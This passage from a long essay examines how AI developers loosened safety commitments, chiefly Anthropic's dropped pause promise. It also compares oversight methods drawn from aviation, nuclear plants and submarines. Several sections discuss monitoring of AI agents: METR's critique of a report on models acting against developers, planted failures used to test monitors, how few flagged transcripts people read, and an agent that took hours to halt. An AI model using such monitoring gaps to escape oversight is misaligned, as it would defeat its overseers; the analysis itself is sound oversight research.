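Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next capability level before adequate safeguards were ready. Anthropic later described this as a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures "that will keep risks below acceptable levels".

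Even the 2023 version of Anthropic's safety policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", according to Williams and Freund, for instance if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer, even an ordinary competitor, had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

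Anthropic also reviewed its first year under the policy and reported four shortfalls, which it still lists on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests finished three days after a three-month deadline, and the new policy extended the interval to six months. Another set of tests was not designed to establish a safety margin that the old policy required, and the new policy asked only for informal estimates. In three of the four cases Anthropic changed or clarified the policy, and in the fourth it began tracking the gaps in its testing.

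Anthropic seems to have changed its rule to match what its staff already did, as the insurer did with its manual. But Anthropic disclosed the shortfalls itself, and its reason for the longer interval was sensible. The three-month deadline had pushed teams to test often but less thoroughly, so the strict rule was itself a source of production pressure.

The next change came on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under its "ASL-3" protections. Anthropic uses these for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It amended a footnote about who ASL-3 security had to keep from stealing a model. The old footnote excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone inside the company whom a state had compromised.

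Anthropic argued that the danger from weapons came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that few employees could steal one. But a single thief could give the model to many people. If 20 employees could steal it and each had a one in 1,000 chance of doing so each year, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 2%. The argument also used no new evidence about insiders. The timing would make sense if Anthropic could not meet the broader standard by the launch, or if it only examined the footnote closely once it had to comply.

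### A pause that depends on rivals

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause and gave competition as a reason. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that "this situation has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

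The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. The old policy would also have required it to protect more capable models against theft by state-level attackers, but the new policy makes this a recommendation for the industry.

Anthropic must still delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It must then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make such an argument. It must then delay until it is at least as safe as they are.

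Neither duty applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when competitive pressure is greatest. The second duty would also be hard to trigger. If each of four rivals independently has a 70% chance of providing the evidence, there is only a 24% chance that all four will.

The burden of proof has also shifted, as it did for Thiokol's engineers on the night before Challenger's launch. Anthropic used to need adequate safeguards to continue, but now its policy obliges it to stop only if it has strong evidence about other companies. It can still choose to stop, as it made explicit in April. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, adds that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. Nobody outside the company can tell when Anthropic has failed to do this, so the statement is not a stop rule.

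### A threshold that was hard to rule out

One of Anthropic's danger thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research, since this could bring on every other risk sooner than expected. Under the old policy, a model reached the first such threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior, remote Anthropic researcher. The company then had to explain how it had reduced the risk from models pursuing goals of their own.

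On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but acknowledged that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and the requirement attached to it. The remaining threshold was the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one.

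Anthropic removed a limit just as its models approached it, which looks bad. But it also began publishing regular Risk Reports, which address many of the same issues for all its public models and some it uses only internally.

Anthropic then revised the definition twice more. Under the July version, it reaches the threshold if its models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the overall pace of progress doubles. The pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without that help. For example, suppose models used to improve ninefold a year on some measure and would now improve only threefold a year without AI, but help from AI keeps the rate at ninefold. AI has then doubled the pace, because two years of threefold growth make a ninefold gain. But this doesn't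 count as a doubling under the policy, because models are improving no faster than before.

Anthropic argues that the threshold should detect runaway acceleration, not a steady pace. This is reasonable, but the definition now leaves out a situation in which AI does much, though not all, of the research and might have many opportunities to sabotage it. The policy covers sabotage separately.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that even after these revisions, Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A document dated one day earlier had concluded, with some uncertainty, that the company's newest released model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the document was about a single model, while the statement to investors was about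 where the company's research was heading.

Many people at Anthropic believed that, under its old policy, progress this fast would require security against state-backed thieves. The company's own plan under the new policy consists of ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, better testing of its safeguards, and a Risk Report with outside review.

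### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed it to release only models whose risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. In April 2025 it revised the framework and announced that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Under the clause's conditions, OpenAI would first confirm that the risks in the world had really changed, and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions limit the clause, although OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Anthropic had widened its own exception concerning competitors six months earlier.

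Google DeepMind has a similar clause. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole, because they would do much less good if only one company adopted them. Whether Google followed its own protocols could depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic used almost the same reasoning a year later.

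These clauses make rivals' behaviour part of the standard, as does the third term in Cyert and March's theory of how organisations set goals. Suppose a company accepts a 1% risk and its loosest rival accepts 5%. If the company moves halfway towards that rival, it accepts 3%. If a third company also moves from 1% to 3%, the loosest company looks less unusual. Both companies can make this move without anyone deciding that 3% is safe. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits how far its standard can fall, but that limit moves with the rival's standard.

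Anthropic also has a clause that could raise its standards in response to rivals. If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, but it doesn't promise to delay a model in the meantime. The clause doesn't cover costly safeguards, which developers are most likely to drop under competitive pressure.

### The case for dropping the promise

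Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change, arguing that stopping alone would not help anyone. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has given the most detailed defence.

Karnofsky thinks that some companies close behind Anthropic would take advantage of a unilateral pause. A pause meant as a warning could make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and hire. A company with a real chance of winning might also be more persuasive when it asks everyone to slow down. Karnofsky accepts that pausing alone could be right in some circumstances, but doubts that anyone can specify them well enough in advance to promise a pause.

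Whether a pause would help depends on how others respond. Let a be the risk that Anthropic's own models add, b the risk from everyone else's, and k the fraction by which a pause would raise the risk from everyone else. Pausing reduces the total risk when

a > k × b

If a is 1% and b is 5%, a pause helps as long as it raises the others' risk by less than a fifth. Nobody has measured k, the proportional change in the others' risk, and even its sign is disputed. Williams and Freund think a pause could have been a credible warning that prompted collective action, in which case k would be negative and pausing would reduce the others' risk as well as the developer's own. Karnofsky expects the opposite in the current political climate.

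Karnofsky's other main argument is that the old policy based its requirements on what would keep risk low, regardless of whether the company could meet them. Anthropic's leadership thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to achieve the security those thresholds required in that time without something close to a pause, possibly lasting years. By contrast, the requirement to make certain models resist misuse was difficult but possible to meet, and Karnofsky believes it got many teams to cooperate on work that would otherwise have stalled.

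A requirement that nobody can meet can also distort the evidence. If staff must stop all development once they conclude that a model is dangerous, they have a strong reason not to conclude it. In the formula from the previous section, a pause makes t, the operator's cost of correcting an error, very large. Anthropic's assessors risked halting their employer's business, much as NaviHealth's staff risked their jobs if they departed from a forecast. Developers could protect the assessment by removing the penalty or by having someone else make it.

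Karnofsky also says the boundary between safe and dangerous turned out to be blurred. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large trial and other efforts, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A policy that requires a pause whenever safety is uncertain might therefore stop a harmless model for a long time. That is a real drawback, but the original promise was arguably a commitment to accept it.

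A public list of safety goals, meant to be ambitious but achievable, has replaced the pause. Anthropic seems to be pursuing these goals. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company wanted to become better by January 2027 at finding ways around its biological and chemical safeguards than all the participants in its public reward programme combined, and it met this goal in October. But meeting goals that a company picked and expected to meet doesn't show that its models are safe enough.

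### What the critics object to

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, mainly because dropping the promise to pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after a closer look. They saw three options. Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it, explain why and add other measures. They preferred the third because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

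If they are right, Anthropic brought its written standard closer to the looser one it already followed in practice, which made the policy more honest without making the company's conduct less safe. But people outside the company had reason to take the promise literally. Williams and Freund acknowledge that many did, that Anthropic failed to correct them, and that some have since lost trust in its commitments.

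They also found promises that Anthropic could have made without waiting for other companies. It could have guaranteed a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required its board's approval before releasing models above a certain capability. Neither would put it far behind a rival, so competition doesn't explain why these promises are missing. Another worry was that other companies would cite Anthropic's change to justify weakening their own policies without adding anything in return.

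The new policy requires additional approval from both Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk other companies already create. This argument needs scrutiny because every company can use it. If five developers each add 2 percentage points of risk, each can truthfully say that most of the risk comes from the others, even though the total is 10%.

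*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses complaints about Anthropic by Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation. Calvin objected to the abandoned commitment and to a second, weaker framework that Anthropic wrote to supplement the first, which contained nothing binding about models it uses internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that both changes were necessary for flexibility and that the company had often put safety ahead of profit. For example, *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months.

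Mowshowitz accepts that the sacrifices on Amodei's list were costly, but thinks that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. The broader criticism is that a company can be the best available and still be "insufficient to meet the moment". A standard that depends on what rivals do can't reveal this problem, because it measures only how Anthropic compares with them.

### From months of testing to days

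A company can keep its written policy and still spend less effort carrying it out. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers had only days to evaluate new models, down from months. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in 2023. One person who worked on those tests told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

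OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. That could be true. Suppose testers take 60 days on average to find a dangerous ability, and are equally likely to find it on any given day. They have a 95% chance of finding it in six months but only an 8% chance in five days. If automation lets them search ten times as fast, their chance in five days rises to about 57%. To have a 95% chance in five days, they would have to search 36 times as fast.

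Automated tests may well achieve that for known dangers, because a computer can run thousands of prepared questions overnight. They are less likely to do so for dangers nobody has thought of, because testers need time to notice something odd and follow it up. OpenAI could test this by giving one team five days with a model and another three months, then comparing what they find.

Competition is a plausible cause of the shorter tests, but testing time also depends on how often a company releases models and how much each one differs from the last. A small update may need only a few days. Axios also reported that testers' time was shrinking in July 2026, more than a year after the launches of spring 2025. Readers cannot tell from either report how many dangerous abilities testers missed.

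In the autumn of 2026 David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to. Robinson was well placed to know how the company prepared its reports, but outsiders cannot easily check his judgement of its whole culture.

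OpenAI paused training for two weeks and added security controls after a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026), a Fortune newsletter that ChinaTechNews republished. This partly supports the company's answer. But OpenAI paused in response to visible harm, and the complaint about testing is that problems may stay hidden until after release.

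### Low risk, for now

Anthropic could defend its looser policy by arguing that its models are still safe. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that there was little risk of catastrophic harm from models acting against their developers' intentions. The first of the argument's eight parts is that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October 2026. Its best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its training of the models to behave well. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made METR think the company's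 monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

METR accepts that the chance of something going wrong is low, but questions how likely Anthropic would be to notice if it did. A low chance of failure can justify light checking, but Anthropic is deliberately making its models more capable, so it can't expect that chance to stay low for the same reason it is low now.

Anthropic may also have less time to improve its methods. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. At that rate, its models could improve as much in six months as they used to in a year, so a conclusion that depends on a model's capabilities being limited goes out of date sooner.

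### Which changes count as erosion?

The table judges each change by whether the company announced it, gave reasons, had new evidence and could go back.

| Change | Announced | Reasons | New evidence | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic tests less often (October 2024) | Yes, with the missed deadline | Rushed tests were worse | A year of experience with the old schedule | Yes |
| Anthropic excludes more insiders (May 2025) | Yes, as a minor revision | Few employees could steal a model | None given | The rule is, but a theft would not be |
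| Anthropic drops the pause (February 2026) | Yes | Rivals, and a badly designed policy | About how the policy worked, not about safer models | Yes, but nothing requires it |
| OpenAI may adjust to a rival (April 2025) | Yes | A rival could change the overall risk | Required before each use | Yes |
| Google DeepMind makes some safeguards depend on others (February 2025) | Yes | They do less good if one company acts alone | None about its models | Yes |
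| OpenAI shortens testing (by April 2025) | No, sources told a newspaper | Greater efficiency, given in reply | Automation, with no direct comparison of results | For the next model only |

Anthropic's removal of the pause requirement counts as erosion because the change was lasting and Anthropic did not justify it with evidence that its models had become safer. Unusually, the company itself named competitive pressure as a reason. Karnofsky's evidence about perverse incentives is a good argument for changing the policy, but a company could act on it without making its duty to stop depend on what rivals do.

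OpenAI's clause is harder to classify. It loosens no requirement until the company uses it, although staff who know about it may take the requirements less seriously. The shorter tests are the most worrying change in the table because they affected models that people were about to use, and OpenAI explained them only after a newspaper had asked. But if OpenAI's automated tests find as much as the longer tests did, the shorter testing did not lower the standard.

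### A delay that no rule required

On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping the promise to pause, Anthropic said it was delaying its next model to improve safety. Pretraining, the first stage of building a model, would start in January instead of November, or later if Amodei was not satisfied with progress. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also describes a pause in general releases of new advanced models.

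Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, mostly from the teams that build its models. The company therefore changed its staffing as well as its schedule, which the bank in Oliva and Sterman's study failed to do when it let its standards slip.

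The delay weakens the claim that slowing down alone would do a company too much harm. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead, six weeks is nearly half its lead. Yet Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. Investors may have been reacting to something else, such as rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, but they evidently did not see the delay as a disaster.

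It doesn't refute Karnofsky, who objected to a binding promise but left room for a voluntary pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. But the debate over version 3.0 was mostly about pauses that might last for years. A promise to delay for six weeks whenever a threshold is crossed would have been much easier to keep, and Williams and Freund did not include it among the three options they considered.

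Another of Amodei's proposals gives a rough measure of how much competition matters. Amodei wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try 14 days on its own, about a sixth to a quarter of what its chief executive proposes for the whole industry. The wait may be shorter partly because the company is being cautious in a first trial, but presumably also because it thinks a longer one would make it lose ground to rivals.

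Amodei also wants the law to block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. This resembles the rule Anthropic imposed on itself in 2023, and it addresses Williams and Freund's complaint that a company worried about its rivals should push harder for regulation. So far, Anthropic has not reinstated its own rule. The company can end the delay in January on its own judgement, and it has published no test that its next model must pass before training begins.

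## Which forms of oversight keep standards from slipping?

At Anthropic, as at NASA and Uber before their accidents, the organisation that wants to go ahead also judges whether doing so is safe. Some forms of oversight reveal that checking has weakened, and others force people to act on it. Revealing the problem is not enough. According to Abraham's sources, the Israeli army measured Lavender's error rate and then accepted it.

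### Making reviewers answer for accuracy

A reviewer who expects to explain a decision later has a personal reason to check it. In the checking formula, let l be the part of the loss that the reviewer already cares about, q the chance that someone traces an uncaught error back to the reviewer, and A what the reviewer suffers when that happens. The acceptance threshold becomes

p* = c / (d × (l + q × A))

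An insurance reviewer who counts only a tenth of a 1,000-minute loss has a threshold of 12.5%. To bring it back to 1.25%, the share of uncaught errors that audits trace (q) times the penalty for each traced error (A) must equal 900 minutes. If audits trace half of all uncaught errors, each penalty must be equivalent to 30 hours of the reviewer's time. If they trace one in twenty, it must be equivalent to 300 hours. Rare audits therefore require harsh penalties, which give people a reason to hide mistakes.

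The best-known experiment is *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), in which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with an imperfect automated aid. They held some students accountable for their overall performance, some for the accuracy of their decisions, others for their speed or steering, and a final group for nothing. Students accountable for accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors of omission and commission. A manager who holds staff accountable only for speed can't expect the same benefit.

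The errors were common enough to leave plenty of room for improvement. In a similar task that Skitka described in *Automation*, a report to NASA, students with an aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without one. Students with the aid also followed its wrong advice about four times out of six.

Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told airline pilots that they would be accountable, but this had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable. Airlines also hold pilots to account already, so the researchers' instruction may have added little.

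In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless they were held accountable. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, noted that researchers had been present as authority figures in earlier experiments, which few workplaces can copy. Wilkins told 20 people that an interview would follow a computer game they played with an automated partner, and told another 20 that nobody was collecting data. The groups played differently, but the interview may not be the reason, because only the second group was told that nobody was collecting data.

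Wilkins also pointed out that nobody knew how long such effects last. The best evidence comes from outside automation. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, more than 1,000 people made forecasts for ten months under randomly assigned rules. Accountable forecasters were more accurate, and their lead grew over time. Holding people accountable for results improved accuracy more than holding them accountable for the quality of their reasoning, but accountability for reasoning led them to share more useful knowledge. However, a bad medical summary may never be noticed, unlike a wrong forecast, which is eventually revealed by the outcome.

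Accountability can also lower people's standards. Wilkins cites a review of psychological research that found accountability helps most when people know in advance that they will have to explain themselves but don't know what their audience thinks. But NaviHealth's case managers reportedly knew that their audience wanted each patient's stay to be close to the forecast.

Paying people for good decisions can also backfire. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tested incentives on 180 people who made decisions with AI advice. Rewards that adapted to the situation reduced overreliance and improved results, but fixed rewards led people to pursue the reward at the expense of good decisions. Part of the problem may be that people feel less responsible when they share a task with a machine, as *Check the box!* suggests in discussing AI in hiring.

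### Planting errors

Airports test their X-ray screeners with *threat image projection*, software that adds a picture of a weapon to the image of a real bag. Screeners judge the bag as usual, and the software then tells them the weapon was fake. Real bombs are so rare that an airport would otherwise have almost no data on how often its screeners catch them.

An office can do the same with an AI tool. Suppose the insurer's manager slips 50 summaries with known errors into a month's work, and the team catches 20. Its catch rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 55%. Suppose the team had caught 35 of 50 in January. If checking had not changed, a fall this large would happen by chance only about three times in a thousand. The manager would have strong evidence that checking had weakened, even if the team's hours and the number of errors it reported had stayed the same. A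 smaller fall, such as from 24 to 20, could easily be due to chance.

The manager can also use the catch rate to estimate how many real errors the team missed. If the team found six real errors that month, and real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, there were about 15 in total (6 / 0.4), and the team missed about nine. The manager then has to remove the planted summaries before anyone pays a claim based on them.

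Planting errors may itself improve checking, because people are worse at noticing things they rarely see. If 1% of the insurer's 1,600 monthly summaries are wrong, adding 50 planted errors makes errors about four times as common. Planted errors also give reviewers regular feedback, which real errors seldom do.

Airports have used these data to find out when attention fades. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for airport security, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more after ten minutes. Their catch rate first fell by 2% and then dropped faster. The EU limits screeners to 20 minutes at a time, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, although researchers know little about how performance changes over longer periods.

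A planted error is useful only if it resembles a real one. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, note that some projected images look artificial, which could let screeners catch them for that reason alone. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends using a large, representative set of threats and pooling the results. If the insurer has ten reviewers, each sees about five of the 50 planted errors. A reviewer who catches two of five could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%, so the manager can judge only the team as a whole.

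The method also tests only whether screeners spot threats in X-ray images, so it can't reveal failures at other steps, such as a bag that nobody sends through the machine. In 2015, undercover investigators reportedly got mock explosives or banned weapons through US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, although the screeners there already worked with projected threats.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers showed that planted errors can measure how well people supervise an AI agent. But this was a single test, and nobody seems to have planted errors for months to see whether this stops the catch rate from falling. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose such tests for the staff who oversee AI agents inside AI companies. Their employer, Apollo Research, has planted failures in agents' work to see what automated monitors at Anthropic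 and OpenAI miss. No company has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind those monitors. Pistillo and colleagues add that the tests probably overstate how well reviewers perform, since people behave differently when they suspect a test.

### Reviewing a random sample

Planted errors only measure how well the checkers catch mistakes, so to estimate the tool's error rate, someone also has to slowly check a random sample of its output, including outputs that nobody found suspicious. At ten minutes each, 50 checks a week would take the insurer just over eight hours, compared with 67 for checking everything. If the checks found 12 errors in 200 summaries after four weeks, the estimated error rate would be 6%, and the true rate would probably be between 3% and 10%.

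Forcing people to review some cases may also keep them in practice. In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) describe such a system, so far only a design, for submarines, where one sailor may have to watch for cyberattacks while doing several other jobs. When the crew is busy, an AI would handle more of the routine alerts by itself, but it would save each of them for a later audit and sometimes make a person review a case anyway. Conklin and colleagues included both features because they expect the sailor to start approving everything otherwise.

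Samples often miss rare faults. Checking 50 outputs a week for a year covers 2,600 outputs, which gives only a 23% chance of finding a fault that affects one in 10,000. If such a fault could kill someone, a clean sample is not enough evidence that the system is safe.

Pistillo and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 of them, and people read about 50 of those. Because people read only flagged transcripts, they learn almost nothing about what the monitors miss. If they also read 50 random transcripts a week, within a year they would have a 93% chance of finding a problem that affects one transcript in 1,000. For a problem that affects one in a million, the chance would be about 0.3%.

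Random samples would show whether the monitors miss common problems, while planted errors are better for testing whether they catch rare and dangerous behaviour. Neither helps much if people respond slowly. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing the case three minutes later, but it took another two and a half hours to stop the agent.

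### Rules that stop the work

US nuclear plants operate under *limiting conditions for operation*, which specify which equipment must be working while the reactor runs. If a plant does not meet a condition, its staff must fix the problem within a set time or shut the reactor down. Under a typical rule, a plant that loses one of its two emergency diesel generators has 72 hours to repair it. If the generator still isn't working by then, the plant has 36 hours to reach cold shutdown. Nobody has to prove first that the reactor is dangerous, whereas Thiokol's engineers felt they had to prove that launching Challenger was unsafe.

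The insurer could adopt a similar rule for its AI tool. If a careful monthly check of 100 random summaries finds four or more errors, staff go back to reading every report themselves. A tool that is wrong 1% of the time would trigger this rule by accident in about 2% of months. A tool that is wrong 5% of the time would trigger it in about 74% of months, and would go undetected two months in a row only 7% of the time. The insurer can debate whether four is the right threshold, but it should decide before it sees the results.

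A stop rule fails if nobody recognises that its condition has occurred. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had to shut down if its reactor vessel leaked at all. Over several years, acid from small leaks ate a hole the size of a football in the vessel's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Staff saw the acid deposits but attributed them to less serious leaks elsewhere. In late 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was worried about cracks at similar plants and drafted an order to close Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of the year. It instead let the plant run until mid-February, and workers found the hole in March. The commission's inspector general concluded that the commission had agreed to wait largely to save the owner money.

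Nuclear plants still routinely shut down under these rules, which suggests that a stop rule can survive commercial pressure. It helps that a shutdown usually lasts days and that every American plant has to follow similar rules. But a pause under Anthropic's promise might have lasted years, and rivals were free to carry on. No published study tests whether a stop rule works for an AI tool.

### Waivers that expire

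Most organisations need some way to make exceptions, but people can grant an exception for a good reason and then forget about it. The board that investigated the Columbia accident counted 3,233 waivers for the shuttle's most critical parts. NASA had left more than a third of them unreviewed for ten years.

A waiver with an end date lapses unless someone defends it again, instead of lasting until someone objects. If the insurer grants ten open-ended waivers a month and nobody objects, it will have 120 in force after a year. If each waiver expires after 90 days, it will have about 30, unless managers keep renewing them.

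People may well keep renewing waivers that expire. Mulloy waived the O-ring launch constraint separately for each of six flights, signing a new waiver each time the last one lapsed. An organisation should therefore count renewals as well as waivers, and perhaps require someone more senior, or from another department, to approve each renewal. This seems sensible, but the evidence for it consists of cases where its absence did harm.

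### Engineers who don't answer for the schedule

The Columbia board thought the wrong people at NASA were granting waivers. It recommended an independent technical authority, a group of engineers who would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and would be the only people allowed to grant waivers from them. NASA's headquarters would fund the group directly, and the group would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

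NASA set up such an authority in early 2005 and gave individual engineers personal warrants to decide technical questions. About a year later, under a new administrator, it replaced this system with one that delegates authority through the directors of its research and flight centres. Engineering and safety staff still have a separate line of appeal, and the projects they oversee do not fund them. But centre directors also want their centres to win work, so the new system is less independent than the board proposed.

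The new arrangement had its hardest test in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both registered a "no-go" for the next shuttle launch because foam might still fall from a part of the fuel tank that nobody had redesigned. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter in the International Space Station. The two officials did not appeal, and the flight went well.

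An independent authority made sure that the person with the final say on that launch knew about the objection, although the launch still went ahead. In 1986, nobody at that level had heard about Thiokol's objection. The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without another loss, but that record is too short to prove much. It rules out only failure rates above about 13% per flight, at 95% confidence.

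The board drew partly on the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which has a far longer record. The submarine Thresher sank in April 1963 with 129 people on board, and the Navy created SUBSAFE that December. It covers only the systems that keep water out of a submarine and let it surface after flooding. A programme manager controls the budget and schedule but can choose only among designs that a separate technical authority has approved. Another group audits the work. Every critical part needs documents proving that it meets the standard, and engineers' confidence does not count as proof.

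By the Navy's count, it lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It has lost one since, the Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. This comparison somewhat overstates the programme's effect, because most of the 16 were older boats that sank before 1946. The Navy lost three submarines in the 18 years from 1946 through 1963. At that rate, it would have lost about ten more by now. The difference is too large to be luck, but SUBSAFE is not the only cause, because submarines and their crews' training also improved in other ways.

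SUBSAFE's reliance on documents is also a weakness. The US Justice Department found that for about 30 years, until 2017, the chief metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, had falsified strength tests on steel castings for submarine hulls. The metallurgist told investigators that one required test, at −100°F, had seemed "stupid". One person had relaxed the Navy's standard without it showing in the paperwork. Retesting a small random sample of castings could have exposed this much earlier. If one casting in ten had a false record, 30 retests would have had a 96% chance of finding at least one.

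Nobody has tried to copy SUBSAFE for an AI tool. Its narrow scope may be the most useful part to imitate, since a company could require complete evidence for the few uses of AI that might kill someone and accept much less evidence for the rest.

### Can a whole organisation resist drift?

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and other researchers at Berkeley studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which did dangerous work with few accidents. These included aircraft carriers and air traffic control. People there treated small failures as warnings, and in an emergency decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank.

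In one story from this research, a sailor reported losing a tool on a carrier's deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day they praised the sailor at a ceremony. In the formula for performance targets, t is what the operator loses by making a correction. The officers had made t negative, so the sailor gained by reporting the mistake.

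In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that some systems are so complex, and leave so little time to recover from errors, that serious accidents are bound to happen however careful people are. He also argued that extra safeguards can increase the risk by adding complexity. Scott Sagan compared Perrow's theory with high reliability theory in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons, and found that Perrow's explained it better.

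One of Sagan's cases comes from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A guard at an air base in Minnesota shot at an intruder, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that also alerted other bases. At one of them, in Wisconsin, faulty wiring rang the alarm for war instead, so a system meant to protect the bases led pilots in nuclear-armed fighters to prepare for take-off before an officer stopped them. Sagan also found that military organisations often explained away such incidents to protect their reputations, and so learned little from them.

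The Berkeley researchers replied that they had never claimed to offer a recipe for avoiding accidents. They had chosen organisations with good records, just as Vaughan had chosen one that had a disaster, so we can't tell from their work how many organisations with the same habits failed anyway. An aircraft carrier's crew also has no customers to lose when it sends its planes elsewhere for an afternoon. The habits the researchers describe are probably worth having, but there is little evidence that a company under commercial pressure could adopt and keep them.

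### What the law requires of AI developers

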